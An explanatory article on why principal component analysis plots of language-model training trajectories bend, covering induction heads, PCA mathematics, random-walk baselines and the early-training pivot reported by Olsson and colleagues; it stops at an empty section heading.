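# Why the training paths of language models bend under principal component analysis, and what causes the bends

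## What is a training trajectory, and how is it reduced to two dimensions?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, of which there can be billions. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time so that the model predicts real text better. Researchers who study training save copies of the model along the way. Taken in order, the copies form a path called the training trajectory. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, reduces this path to a two-dimensional curve.

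The curve for a training run can swing sharply to one side, or move along an axis and then come back, even though the model's loss, its average error, falls almost steadily. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known of these bends, which occurs early in training, about when models become better at using the earlier part of a text. Its cause is still in question, and any answer depends on what the points and axes of the plot represent.

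### Checkpoints in parameter space and in output space

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The training algorithm, or optimiser, takes a batch of text, calculates a small change to the parameters that should lower the average loss, and applies it. A loss curve shows only this average, and the losses on individual tokens can change in quite different ways.

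A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one moment of training. The spacing between checkpoints varies a good deal. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each of their small models, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at step numbers that doubled each time.

One of the two ways to turn a checkpoint into a point is to use its parameters as coordinates. A model with D parameters is then a point in D-dimensional space, and the distance between two checkpoints measures how much the parameters changed. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) uses this method to follow single blocks of a small model, each with about 3.1 million parameters, through 51 checkpoints.

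The other way is to record what the checkpoint does. Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 text samples and recorded the loss on one token from each sample, using the same tokens every time. These 10,000 losses form the per-token loss vector, which gives the checkpoint's position in output space. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies small models that predict numbers, and uses the predictions instead of the losses. Each checkpoint makes 16 predictions on each of 512 input sequences, which gives 8,192 coordinates.

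Parameter space and output space differ because different parameters can compute the same function. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the layers pass information to one another through a shared vector at each position, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one can rotate this vector, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotated model is at a different point in parameter space but the same point in output space, so a bend in one space need not appear in the other. Output space also allows comparisons between models of different sizes, which cannot share a parameter space because their parameter lists have different lengths but can all be evaluated on the same tokens. However, 10,000 tokens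 only sample a model's behaviour, and each loss depends only on the probability the model gave the correct token, not on how it distributed the remaining probability.

### In-context learning and the induction circuit

Another way to summarize the per-token losses is to group them by position in the text. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. In-context learning here means this improvement, which happens without any change to the parameters. (Other authors use the term more narrowly, for picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt.) Olsson and colleagues measure this improvement with an in-context learning score, the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. If those losses were 3.5 and 3.2, the improvement would be 0.3. Their paper subtracts in both orders, so only the size of the difference is meaningful.

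They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, a text's language and document type are clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples. Because the score is a difference, it would also rise if a model got worse at the 50th token, and it doesn't distinguish between different uses of context.

One simple mechanism that produces in-context learning uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier position is normalised to give a weight, which sets how much information the head brings forward from the earlier position. When the weight is large, the head "attends" to the earlier token.

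In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from Olsson and colleagues, we can treat each word as a token. A head in the first layer, called the previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position. The position of "sat" then encodes both "sat" and the "cat" before it. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) writes the result for position s as the pair [x₍s−1₎, x₍s₎]. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, forms a query from the second "cat" and compares it with the preceding-token half of each earlier position. The best match is at "sat", so the head copies "sat" forward, and the model gives "sat" a higher probability of coming next. The two heads together form the induction circuit. Unlike a memorised table of common word sequences, the circuit works for any two tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data.

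The circuit is hard to trace through the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. They feed the model a repeated string of random tokens, so that knowledge of language doesn't help predict the string. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the probability of that token (copying).

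A standard one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit. All heads in a layer read the same input in parallel, so when the matching head computes its scores, no other head has yet recorded at the position of "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". Each score depends only on the two tokens being compared and their positions. According to Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus "skip-trigrams", rules by which a token somewhere earlier in the text changes what is likely to follow the current one. Skip-trigrams let the model do some crude copying.

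Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the same task only if the number of heads, times the embedding dimension, times the bits of precision, grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. In the proof, one person holds k secret bits and another wants one of them, but the first doesn't know which. Together they write the bits and the request into one text whose correct induction answer is the wanted bit. A one-layer head reduces everything the first person contributed to one averaged vector and one normalising number. Since any of the k bits might be wanted, these summaries must have room for all k across all the heads.

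The theorem concerns growth, though, and is quite a weak constraint at practical sizes. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the product of heads, dimensions and bits is about 147,000, so the bound alone would not rule out a one-layer model of that size. The structural obstacle, which applies to the circuit, is firmer.

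### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. Carroll and colleagues trace its use on trajectories to a 1993 method from molecular biology, which researchers later applied in neuroscience and deep learning. The procedure for a single training run is as follows.

1. Write each of the T checkpoints as a row of n numbers (parameters, losses or predictions) and stack the rows into a matrix X with T rows and n columns.
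2. Subtract from every column its own mean, so that the cloud of points centres on zero.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one, and Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal.
4. Read the first column of V as the first principal component, PC1. Of all possible directions, this is the one along which the checkpoints vary most. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on.
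5. Multiply the centred matrix by V. Each checkpoint now has a score on each component, which is its coordinate along that direction.
6. Divide σₖ² by the sum of all the squared singular values to get the share of the total variance that component k accounts for.

Plotting the PC1 score against the PC2 score and joining the points in training order gives the familiar curve. The order is used only to join the points, so shuffling the rows of X would not change the components.

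An invented run with four checkpoints and two tokens shows how loss can fall while a score reverses.

| Checkpoint | Loss on token A | Loss on token B | Average loss | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.24 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4.24 | −0.71 |

PC1 weights the two tokens equally, so its score falls with the average loss, and it accounts for 95.2 per cent of the variance. PC2 is the contrast between them, the loss on A minus the loss on B. Its score rises because the model learns B first, then falls as A catches up, although the loss never increases on either token. The sign of a component is arbitrary, but flipping it would not remove the reversal in PC2. With 10,000 tokens there are many more contrasts of this kind, and the average loss shows none of them.

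A score can therefore reverse direction while training progresses normally. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA bends even a path of purely random steps into smooth curves, so a reversal need not reflect anything in the model.

### Centring, joint fits and a different use of PCA

Some authors do not subtract the mean before decomposing the matrix. Xu instead subtracts the initial parameters from every checkpoint, so that each row is a displacement from the start. Xu's reason is that centring would remove the steady drift away from the starting point. Centred PCA finds the principal directions of XᵀX/T − x̄x̄ᵀ, where x̄ is the mean row written as a column, and uncentred PCA finds those of XᵀX/T.

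That seems too strong. Centring subtracts the same vector from every row, which changes the reference point but leaves a steady movement visible as a spread around the mean, as in the table above. Uncentred PCA finds the direction that best accounts for distance from the start, and this direction leans towards the checkpoints' average position. With Xu's method, PC1's share for the four checkpoints in the table is 97.7 per cent instead of 95.2, and PC1 tilts towards token B. The gap is small here, but the two percentages measure different things, so a centred share in one paper is not comparable with an uncentred share in another. *Structural Inference* (2025) centres the data and then rescales every column to the same variance, so that a few coordinates with large values do not dominate.

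A second choice is whether to fit PCA to one run or to several together. In joint PCA, the checkpoints of all the runs go into a single matrix, so the runs share one mean and one set of axes. Olsson and colleagues stacked 200 checkpoints from each of 12 small models into a matrix of 2,400 rows, and treated their six large models as a separate group. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) averages over every run and every time step before computing the covariance. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also uses joint PCA, for Pythia, a public family of language models in several sizes.

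Comparing two curves directly requires a joint fit, because separate fits give each run its own axes. But the axes of a joint fit depend on which runs are included. They reflect variance from differences between the models as well as from changes during training, and runs with more checkpoints influence them more. Adding or dropping one model can therefore change the shape of every other curve in the plot.

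Some studies of language models also apply PCA to data whose rows are not checkpoints. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) applies it to the activations of a trained model, which are the internal vectors the model computes while processing a text. The resulting curves show how these vectors change from layer to layer, with the model's training already finished. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies PCA to the matrix that converts a model's final internal vector into a score for each token. It fits PCA to each checkpoint separately, and also fits one set of directions to the rows of many checkpoints together. A fit to a single checkpoint describes how the model arranges its vocabulary at that point in training, so it cannot show a path that bends over training.

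### Turns and kinks

Writers use "bend" or "pivot" for two different things, turns and kinks. A turn is a point where the checkpoints' scores on some component stop rising and start to fall, or the reverse. It is easiest to see when the scores on that component are plotted against training time, which Carroll and colleagues call a PC-over-time curve. A kink is an abrupt change in the direction of the path, whether or not any score reverses. If the step from each checkpoint to the next is drawn as an arrow, a kink appears as an angle between successive arrows that is much larger than the angles just before and after it.

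The run in the table has a turn in PC2 but no kink, because its direction changes by the same 27 degrees at each of the two middle checkpoints. A run can also have a kink without a turn. If the scores were (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0.2), (2.1, 1.2) and (2.2, 2.2), both would rise throughout, but the path's direction would change by 79 degrees at the third point.

Whether a turn appears depends on the axis as well as the path. In the table, the losses on A and B both fall at every checkpoint, so the path never turns along the original axes. It reverses only along the contrast that PCA found, and fitting PCA to this run together with others might give a different contrast.

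Rotating or flipping the axes within the plane does not change a kink, but other choices do. Plotting software often stretches PC2 to fill the page, which changes the angles in the plot. Projecting the path onto the plane can make a smooth curve look like a corner, as happens with a coil of wire seen from certain angles, and it can hide a real corner that lies outside the plane. If checkpoints are sparse, a gradual curve between two saves appears as a sharp bend because the plot joins the saved points with straight lines.

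## Which bends does principal component analysis produce by itself?

Centred PCA of a single training run almost always gives PC2 scores that turn at least once. PCA's construction of its components causes this turn, so it would appear even in a run where nothing notable happened. The construction doesn't determine when the turn happens or how sharp it is, so any evidence about the model has to come from those details.

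### Why the PC2 scores must turn

Scores on two different components are always uncorrelated. Let X be the centred matrix of checkpoints, and let v₁ and v₂ be the directions of PC1 and PC2. The two lists of scores are then Xv₁ and Xv₂. Each list adds up to zero because X is centred, so the lists are uncorrelated if their dot product, v₁ᵀXᵀXv₂, is zero. Since v₂ is an eigenvector of XᵀX, with XᵀXv₂ = λ₂v₂, the dot product equals λ₂v₁ᵀv₂, which is zero because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular.

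Now suppose that neither list ever fell. Call the scores a₁ to a_T on PC1 and b₁ to b_T on PC2. Chebyshev's sum inequality rules this out, and its proof rests on one identity:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ) = 2T Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ − 2(Σᵢ aᵢ)(Σᵢ bᵢ)

The right-hand side is zero, because the products add up to zero and so does each list. On the left, the later checkpoint of any pair has a score at least as high on both components, so the two differences never have opposite signs and no term in the sum is negative. The term that compares the first checkpoint with the last is strictly positive, unless one of the lists never changes at all. The left-hand side is therefore positive, which contradicts its being equal to zero. If one list rises and the other falls, flipping the sign of one component gives the same contradiction.

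At most one component of a run can therefore have scores that only ever move in one direction. PC1 often does, since it tends to follow the overall progress of training. Every other component must then reverse direction at least once, unless the path is perfectly straight and the PC2 scores are all zero. The same limit applies to the uncentred PCA that Xu uses. Every score there begins at zero, so two scores that each moved in one direction would each keep the same sign, and their products could not sum to zero, as PCA requires.

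Joint PCA constrains each run less, because the products of the PC1 and PC2 scores have to sum to zero only over all the runs together. Suppose run A has the outputs (0, 0), (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and run B has (0, 0), (1, −0.5), (2, −1). In a joint fit, PC1 is the first output and PC2 is the second. The products sum to 1 for run A and −1 for run B, so the total is zero even though neither run reverses direction on either component.

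When one run turns in a joint plot and another does not, the orthogonality of the components cannot explain the difference. Carroll and colleagues interpret their own joint plots this way. They accept that PCA produces the same kind of general shapes for random paths, but regard the deviations between models as meaningful. This argument weakens as the runs become more alike. If every run follows nearly the same path, orthogonality constrains each run almost as much as it constrains the pooled scores, and PCA alone could again produce a turn that all the runs share.

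### Two skills learned in turn

In the four-checkpoint run of the previous section, PC2 reversed although no loss ever rose. A smaller example shows that one cannot tell from the plot alone whether a model gained something and then lost it. Suppose a model has two outputs, A and B, that each measure a skill. The model learns A, then learns B, and never loses either, so its outputs at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The outputs have equal variance and are positively correlated, so PC1 is their sum divided by √2 and PC2 is the difference A − B divided by √2. PC1 accounts for 75 per cent of the variance and PC2 for 25 per cent.

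| Checkpoint | Outputs if both skills last | Outputs if B is temporary | PC1 score in both cases | PC2 score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 0.71 | −0.24 |

If the model keeps both skills, PC2 rises while the model learns A and falls while it learns B, so PC2 reverses when the model switches from learning A to learning B.

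In the middle column of outputs, B actually rises to 0.71 and returns to zero while A keeps growing. PCA gives this path the same scores and shares of variance as the path where both skills last, because the two paths are mirror images and the sign of a component is arbitrary. Their plots look the same. The paths differ in the direction of PC2, which is the contrast between A and B when both skills last, and B alone when B is temporary. A researcher who wants to claim that a model unlearned something therefore has to find outputs or losses that reverse in the original columns of the matrix.

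### The random-walk baseline

A random walk, in which every step is an independent random vector, shows how PCA represents a path with no events. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random directions are almost perpendicular. We can therefore treat the walk as T checkpoints joined by mutually perpendicular steps of length one, for which we can calculate the PCA scores exactly.

1. Let D be the matrix that subtracts each checkpoint from the next one. Applied to the centred matrix X, it returns the matrix of steps, R. Since the steps are perpendicular and have length one, RRᵀ is the identity matrix.
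2. Up to scale, the scores on the components are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the T-by-T table of dot products between centred checkpoints. Because DX = R, this table is the inverse of DᵀD for any list of numbers that adds up to zero.
3. DᵀD has 2 along its diagonal (1 in the two corners) and −1 beside it. At each interior checkpoint it returns twice the score minus the scores of the two neighbours, a discrete form of the second derivative with its sign reversed. Cosines keep their shape under this operation. The eigenvectors are cos(πk(t − ½)/T) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where t numbers the checkpoints, and the eigenvalues are 4 sin²(πk/2T).
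4. The variance along component k is proportional to the inverse, 1/(4 sin²(πk/2T)). In a long run this is close to T²/(π²k²) for the leading components.
5. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two checkpoints equals the number of steps between them. Averaging over all pairs gives a total of (T² − 1)/6 for the same quantity. Component k therefore takes a share of 6/(π²k²).

PC1 explains 61 per cent of the variance, PC2 15 per cent and PC3 7 per cent. The PC1 score follows half a cosine wave, so it moves in one direction from start to finish. PC2 follows a whole wave and turns halfway through the run, and PC3 turns at one third and two thirds. Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. The curve is a parabola for PC1 against PC2, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and an S-shaped cubic for PC1 against PC3.

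Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein got the same cosines and the same shares by a different method. They replaced DᵀD with a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, and argued that the difference between the two matrices disappears in long runs. An anonymous reviewer of their paper complained that this step and others lacked rigour, and that the conclusions "can only be trusted on a very qualitative level". For the plain random walk the objection doesn't matter much, because the exact calculation gives the same result. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions also agreed closely with the formula. They found that the distribution of the random steps makes little difference, as long as its average is zero and it spreads over many more dimensions than there are steps.

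With three checkpoints, the exact formula gives variances in the ratio of 1 to ⅓, or 75 and 25 per cent. The example of two lasting skills gave the same shares because learning A and then B produces two perpendicular steps of equal length. A model that acquired a thousand unrelated skills, one after another and all equally large, would trace the random-walk curve exactly. A close resemblance to the baseline therefore shows that no particular event in the path stands out in the plot, though the model may still have been learning.

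A high share of variance in the first few components does not by itself show that a training path is unusually simple. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report on their conference poster that the first two components typically capture over 80 per cent of the variance in neural network training. In a random walk in an unlimited number of dimensions, the first two components capture 76 per cent and the first 12 capture 95 per cent. A researcher who measures such a share in a language model should compare it with these random-walk figures, not with zero.

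### Drift, momentum and shrinking steps

Training differs from a plain random walk in several ways, most obviously in having a direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark that if a walk also drifts steadily, PC1 captures the drift and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the leading component of a driftless walk is a half cosine, which moves in only one direction, as PC1 already does. Two such components would be correlated with each other, and principal components are always uncorrelated.

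PC2 keeps the same curve when steady drift is added. The curve is a whole cosine wave, which is symmetric about the middle of the run and therefore uncorrelated with steady movement, so drift changes neither its shape nor its variance. Drift increases PC1's share of the variance and leaves the turn in PC2 at the halfway point. Evidence that a model moved steadily in some direction therefore does not suggest that its turn is meaningful.

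Many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that momentum does not change the cosines, but in runs of limited length it moves some variance towards the leading components. This shift disappears when the run is long enough.

They also studied a random walk in a quadratic potential (an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process), a bowl in which the pull towards the bottom grows with distance. At each step the walker loses a fraction α of its displacement from the bottom and receives a new random push. A walker that starts at the bottom at first moves almost as if there were no pull. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the pushes, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) from the bottom if the pushes have an average squared length of one. For α = 0.01, this happens after about 50 steps, at a distance of about 7. From then on, in a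 space of many dimensions, the walker wanders around a sphere of that radius and practically never returns to the bottom.

The smooth curves remain only if the run is short compared with this settling time. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a plain random walk, while those for α = 0.1 were unrecognisable. Real loss surfaces curve steeply in some directions and gently in others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the gently curved directions come to dominate the PCA plot because movement along them hasn't yet settled, so the cosines persist.

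Shrinking steps matter most for an early bend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein noticed that plots of a whole training run, in which updates are larger at the start than at the end, resemble a random walk whose steps decay exponentially. The derivation above extends to unequal steps if DᵀQ⁻¹D replaces DᵀD, where the diagonal matrix Q holds the squared length of each step. If the steps shrink steadily to a tenth of their initial length over the run, the second component turns about 26 per cent of the way through rather than halfway. A slowing optimiser alone can therefore cause a turn in the first part of training.

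### Comparison with real networks

For the comparison with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The other was ResNet-50-v2, a deep network trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger set. They saved the parameters at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and every 100 steps in between. ResNet-50-v2 has about 25 million parameters, too many for PCA to handle directly, so they first projected each checkpoint onto 30,000 random directions.

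In the middle of training, the curves of ResNet-50-v2 looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was extra variance along PC1, which bent the two ends of the parabola slightly outwards, as a large drift would. The resemblance weakened later in training. The linear model looked more like a random walk that had settled in its bowl, with noise in the higher components. Another reviewer had asked for a small fully connected network, and the published abstract includes one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In that abstract, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report that all three models resemble a random walk with drift.

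ResNet-50-v2 reached an accuracy of 71 per cent, so it was learning while its parameters traced these curves. The result is a reason for caution about parameter-space plots in general, although none of the three models processes language. It is weaker evidence about output space, where one improvement in the model can lower the losses on thousands of tokens at once and the steps need not be close to perpendicular.

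### Smooth data in general

These bends do not require randomness. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn showed that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that do not themselves oscillate, as long as the signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude in a commentary in the same journal, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, that very different datasets can have similar components, so the shape of a component is weak evidence of what produced it.

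The reason is easiest to see in data that change slowly, where most of the variance lies in slow patterns. PC1 is then the slowest pattern, often a simple rise from beginning to end. PC2 must be uncorrelated with PC1, and the slowest pattern that meets this condition goes out and comes back. Each further component has more reversals. Carroll and colleagues cite Shinn for the point that smooth processes other than random walks give deformed versions of the same cosines. The turn remains in these versions but may be off-centre.

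*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) explains the cosines through the table of dot products between checkpoints. If each dot product depends only on how far apart the two checkpoints are, every row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are approximately sine and cosine waves. This explains data that fluctuate around a fixed level well, but it doesn't quite fit a random walk, where the dot products grow with distance from the start. For a random walk, the inverse of the table, DᵀD, has the shifted-row pattern instead. The post also gives earlier examples of the problem misleading people. A 2016 study of network training found unexplained oscillations in its PCA plots, and a 1994 book on human genetics found periodic effects in PCA of genetic data, which Novembre and Stephens explained in 2008.

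Language models plausibly produce signals that are shifted copies of one another, and PCA can split such signals into more than one component. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but with slightly different delays. A neuron with strength aᵢ and time shift τᵢ has the response aᵢz(t + τᵢ), which for small shifts is approximately aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t). The data then contain a second pattern, the rate of change z′, which PCA extracts as a separate component. This extra component reflects only the neurons' differences in timing.

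Per-token losses could behave in the same way. Suppose the loss on every token falls along the same S-shaped curve f(t), a little earlier for some tokens and a little later for others. PC1 then follows f, and PC2 follows the rate of change of f, which is near zero before and after the drop and largest in size in the middle. PC2 would swing out and return, turning when learning is fastest, even though no token's loss ever increased. The turn would correctly date a real event, but it would be a mistake to interpret the return as a second process that undid the first.

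### Shortening the run or respacing its checkpoints

The position of the baseline's turn depends on the window of checkpoints, so changing the window can help identify that turn. This check is derived from the formulas above and is not a published test. It compares a random walk with a path that goes straight, turns sharply and then goes straight again.

Scores change at a constant rate along a straight stretch of path, so the scores on any component can turn only at the corner. Dropping checkpoints from the end of the run tilts the components but doesn't move the corner. The turn of the random walk is always halfway through the checkpoints the researcher keeps. The table is for a run of 200 evenly spaced checkpoints with a corner at checkpoint 40.

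| Checkpoints kept | PC2 turn of the random walk | PC2 turn of the path with a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | about 100 | 40 |
| 1 to 120 | about 60 | 40 |
| 1 to 80 | about 40 | 40 |
| 1 to 60 | about 30 | 40 |

With 80 checkpoints, the two paths turn at the same place, so a single window isn't enough to tell them apart. The PCA must also be refit for each window, because hiding the later part of an existing plot leaves the axes unchanged, and the turn doesn't move for either path.

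Respacing the checkpoints works in a similar way. Suppose a researcher saves several hundred checkpoints between step 100 and step 100,000. If they are evenly spaced, the random walk turns near step 50,000. If they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the step, so that most of them come early, the formula for unequal steps puts the turn near step 25,000. A sharp corner stays at the same training step under either spacing, to within the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues compared the two spacings for their regression models and got fairly different curves.

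The check can mislead in two ways. If the steps shrink during training, the baseline's turn moves less than in the table. For steps that shrink to a tenth of their initial length, dropping the second half of the run moves the turn from about 26 per cent to about 18 per cent of the original length, which could be hard to notice if checkpoints are sparse. A real change of direction can also be gradual. A path that follows a gentle arc at constant speed turns halfway through any window, just as a random walk does, so a turn that moves does not rule out a real change of direction.

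Actual training probably mixes wandering with corners. The turn in PC2 may then shift somewhat while the kink stays at its step, so it is better to follow the kink than the highest or lowest score. A kink that stays at the same step under several windows and spacings is good evidence that the path changed direction there, but not of what in the model or the optimiser caused the change.

### Can a turn produced by PCA still mark a stage of training?

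Researchers who know about these effects disagree over how much suspicion they justify. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* (Vaintrob, 2025) plots the first two principal components of random walks. A walk in 5 dimensions looks random. With 25 dimensions and 250 points, the path begins to look suspiciously orderly, and by 500 dimensions it appears to cross the plot purposefully, moving down and then up.

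In a project with Nina Panickssery, Vaintrob plotted the output of a sampler, a program that explores the surroundings of a trained network by taking partly random steps. Every large-scale measurement indicated that the sampler was unbiased, but the plot showed a curve that looked purposeful. The two concluded that the sampler must be biased in some hidden directions, and Vaintrob realised only later that random steps give similar pictures. He therefore recommends a "blanket suspicion" of attractive pictures from PCA when looking for consistent large-scale behaviour.

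The post also treats a random walk as a sign that the process is not learning. That seems too strong, because learning a long series of unrelated skills produces the same curve. Independent random steps do imply an absence of learning, but the PCA plot cannot show that the steps were random.

One commenter under *The purposeful drunkard* agrees that published work has misread these curves but argues against dismissing them altogether. According to the commenter, when a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock" that tracks how far development has progressed, which can differ greatly from how many steps have passed. The extreme point of PC2 then tends to line up with the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the middle of the run. The commenter reports seeing this in a few systems.

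This view has considerable support. Carroll and colleagues found that their models' PC1 scores closely track the loss, as expected of a clock of this kind. In the simplest case, the example of two lasting skills, PC2 turns exactly when the first skill is complete and the second begins. If the model had then remained unchanged for a long time, the turn would still have occurred at that point rather than in the middle of the run.

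But every process has a midpoint, whether or not anything happens there, and PC2 turns halfway through even a random walk. When Vaintrob asked whether phase transitions occur around the midpoint, the commenter replied that there was no general connection. The commenter conjectured that, where such transitions exist, the turns of successive components will tend to mark them. PC2 divides the range of PC1 in half, and later components divide it further. The commenter had got "some way towards proving that" before moving on to other work, and advised readers to treat the idea with caution. For now, the conjecture justifies looking for an event near a turn but not assuming there is one.

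Other comments suggest statistical safeguards. One notes that PC1's share of the variance tends to be at least 61 per cent for a random walk in any number of dimensions. This is correct on average, because PCA picks the direction of greatest variance for each walk, which can only raise PC1's variance above the derived value. In few dimensions the curve is no longer smooth, but PC1's share remains large.

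Another commenter suggests permuting the data to destroy their correlations, running PCA again and comparing the variances. This would be too easy to pass as a test for meaningful bends, because permutation also destroys the smoothness of the path, so even an ordinary random walk would stand out from the permuted data. A fairer comparison would keep the length and order of the steps, choose at random whether to reverse each one, and add them up again. The resulting paths would have no consistent direction, and a researcher could see how often they bend as early or as sharply as the real run.

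Carroll and colleagues write that turning points in such plots are not necessarily meaningful and ideally need support from independent evidence. They interpret the turns in their own PC2 curves only because the turns coincide with the steps at which the models' loss on unfamiliar tasks is lowest, and they measured that loss without PCA.

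## What bends have been observed in the outputs of language models?

The question of why training paths bend goes back to a plot by Olsson and colleagues. They followed 34 transformers through training, projected the per-token losses on 10,000 fixed tokens onto two principal components, and found that the paths abruptly changed direction early in training. They call this change a pivot. It happened while the models were becoming much better at in-context learning. Only the one-layer models did not pivot, and they also learned little from context.

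### The pivot and its window

Twelve of the 34 models are small, with one to six layers. Half of these have only attention layers, and half also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Six larger models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Another twelve have the same designs as the small models but were trained on a dataset of internet books. The last four come from an experiment with a modified architecture.

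An unusual stretch of text is unlikely to explain the pivot. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so such a stretch could have disturbed many runs at the same moment. But the models trained on books went through the same change, and the one-layer models did not, even though they saw the same text as the deeper ones.

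The losses are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Before the change, the models predicted the 500th token less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th, and afterwards about 0.4 nats better. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The gap then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of every size with more than one layer. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of those two positions. Before the change, the loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it kept falling well beyond that point.

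The paper's main text puts the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, but its description of the small models puts it between about 1 and 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues outline a window on the PCA plots. They chose it from the rate of change of the in-context learning score, not from the shape of the path, so the match between the window and the pivot isn't circular.

### The one-layer comparison

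According to the paper's appendix, the joint PCA of the 12 small models included the two with a single layer. A joint PCA doesn't force any particular run to turn, so the missing pivot reflects a real difference between the models.

The timing of the pivot is not surprising on its own. The small models trained for about 10 billion tokens, with evenly spaced checkpoints. A random walk over the same checkpoints would turn at about 5 billion tokens, and one whose steps shrink to a tenth of their initial length would turn at about 2.6 billion. A slowing optimiser could therefore have produced a turn at roughly the right time, but it would have slowed down in the one-layer models too, and they should then have bent in the same way.

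The contrast has limits, though. Ten of the 12 small models have more than one layer, so the shared axes mostly describe how those ten change. A one-layer model could bend sharply in a direction that the plane doesn't show. Depth also lets a model do many things besides form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer observation "pretty weak evidence" on its own.

No such comparison is possible within the separate fit for the six larger models, because the smallest of them has four layers. Their paths also resemble one another, so PCA could produce a common turn in them much as it does in a single run. For all but the two largest, the middle one of their few checkpoints is at about 4.3 billion tokens, which is inside the window. A random walk with steps of equal length between those checkpoints would turn there. The real steps were probably unequal, but the pivot in the larger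 models is still weak evidence by itself. It is useful mainly because it resembles the pivot in the small models.

### Which predictions changed

A turn in a PC2 score doesn't show that any loss went up, so it helps to look at individual tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the text.

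The name "Dursleys" appears repeatedly in the paragraph and consists of several tokens, the last of which is "leys". During the phase change, the loss on one of the later occurrences of "leys" fell sharply. However, the loss on "Potter" rose at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so after the phase change the model wrongly predicted "Dursley" again.

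At least one loss therefore reversed in the original data. The model got worse at one prediction because it had got better at using repetition. Olsson and colleagues offer the passage only as an anecdote, and we can't tell from two tokens how much of the pivot comes from losses that rose and how much from losses that fell at different times.

### A two-layer model in five stages

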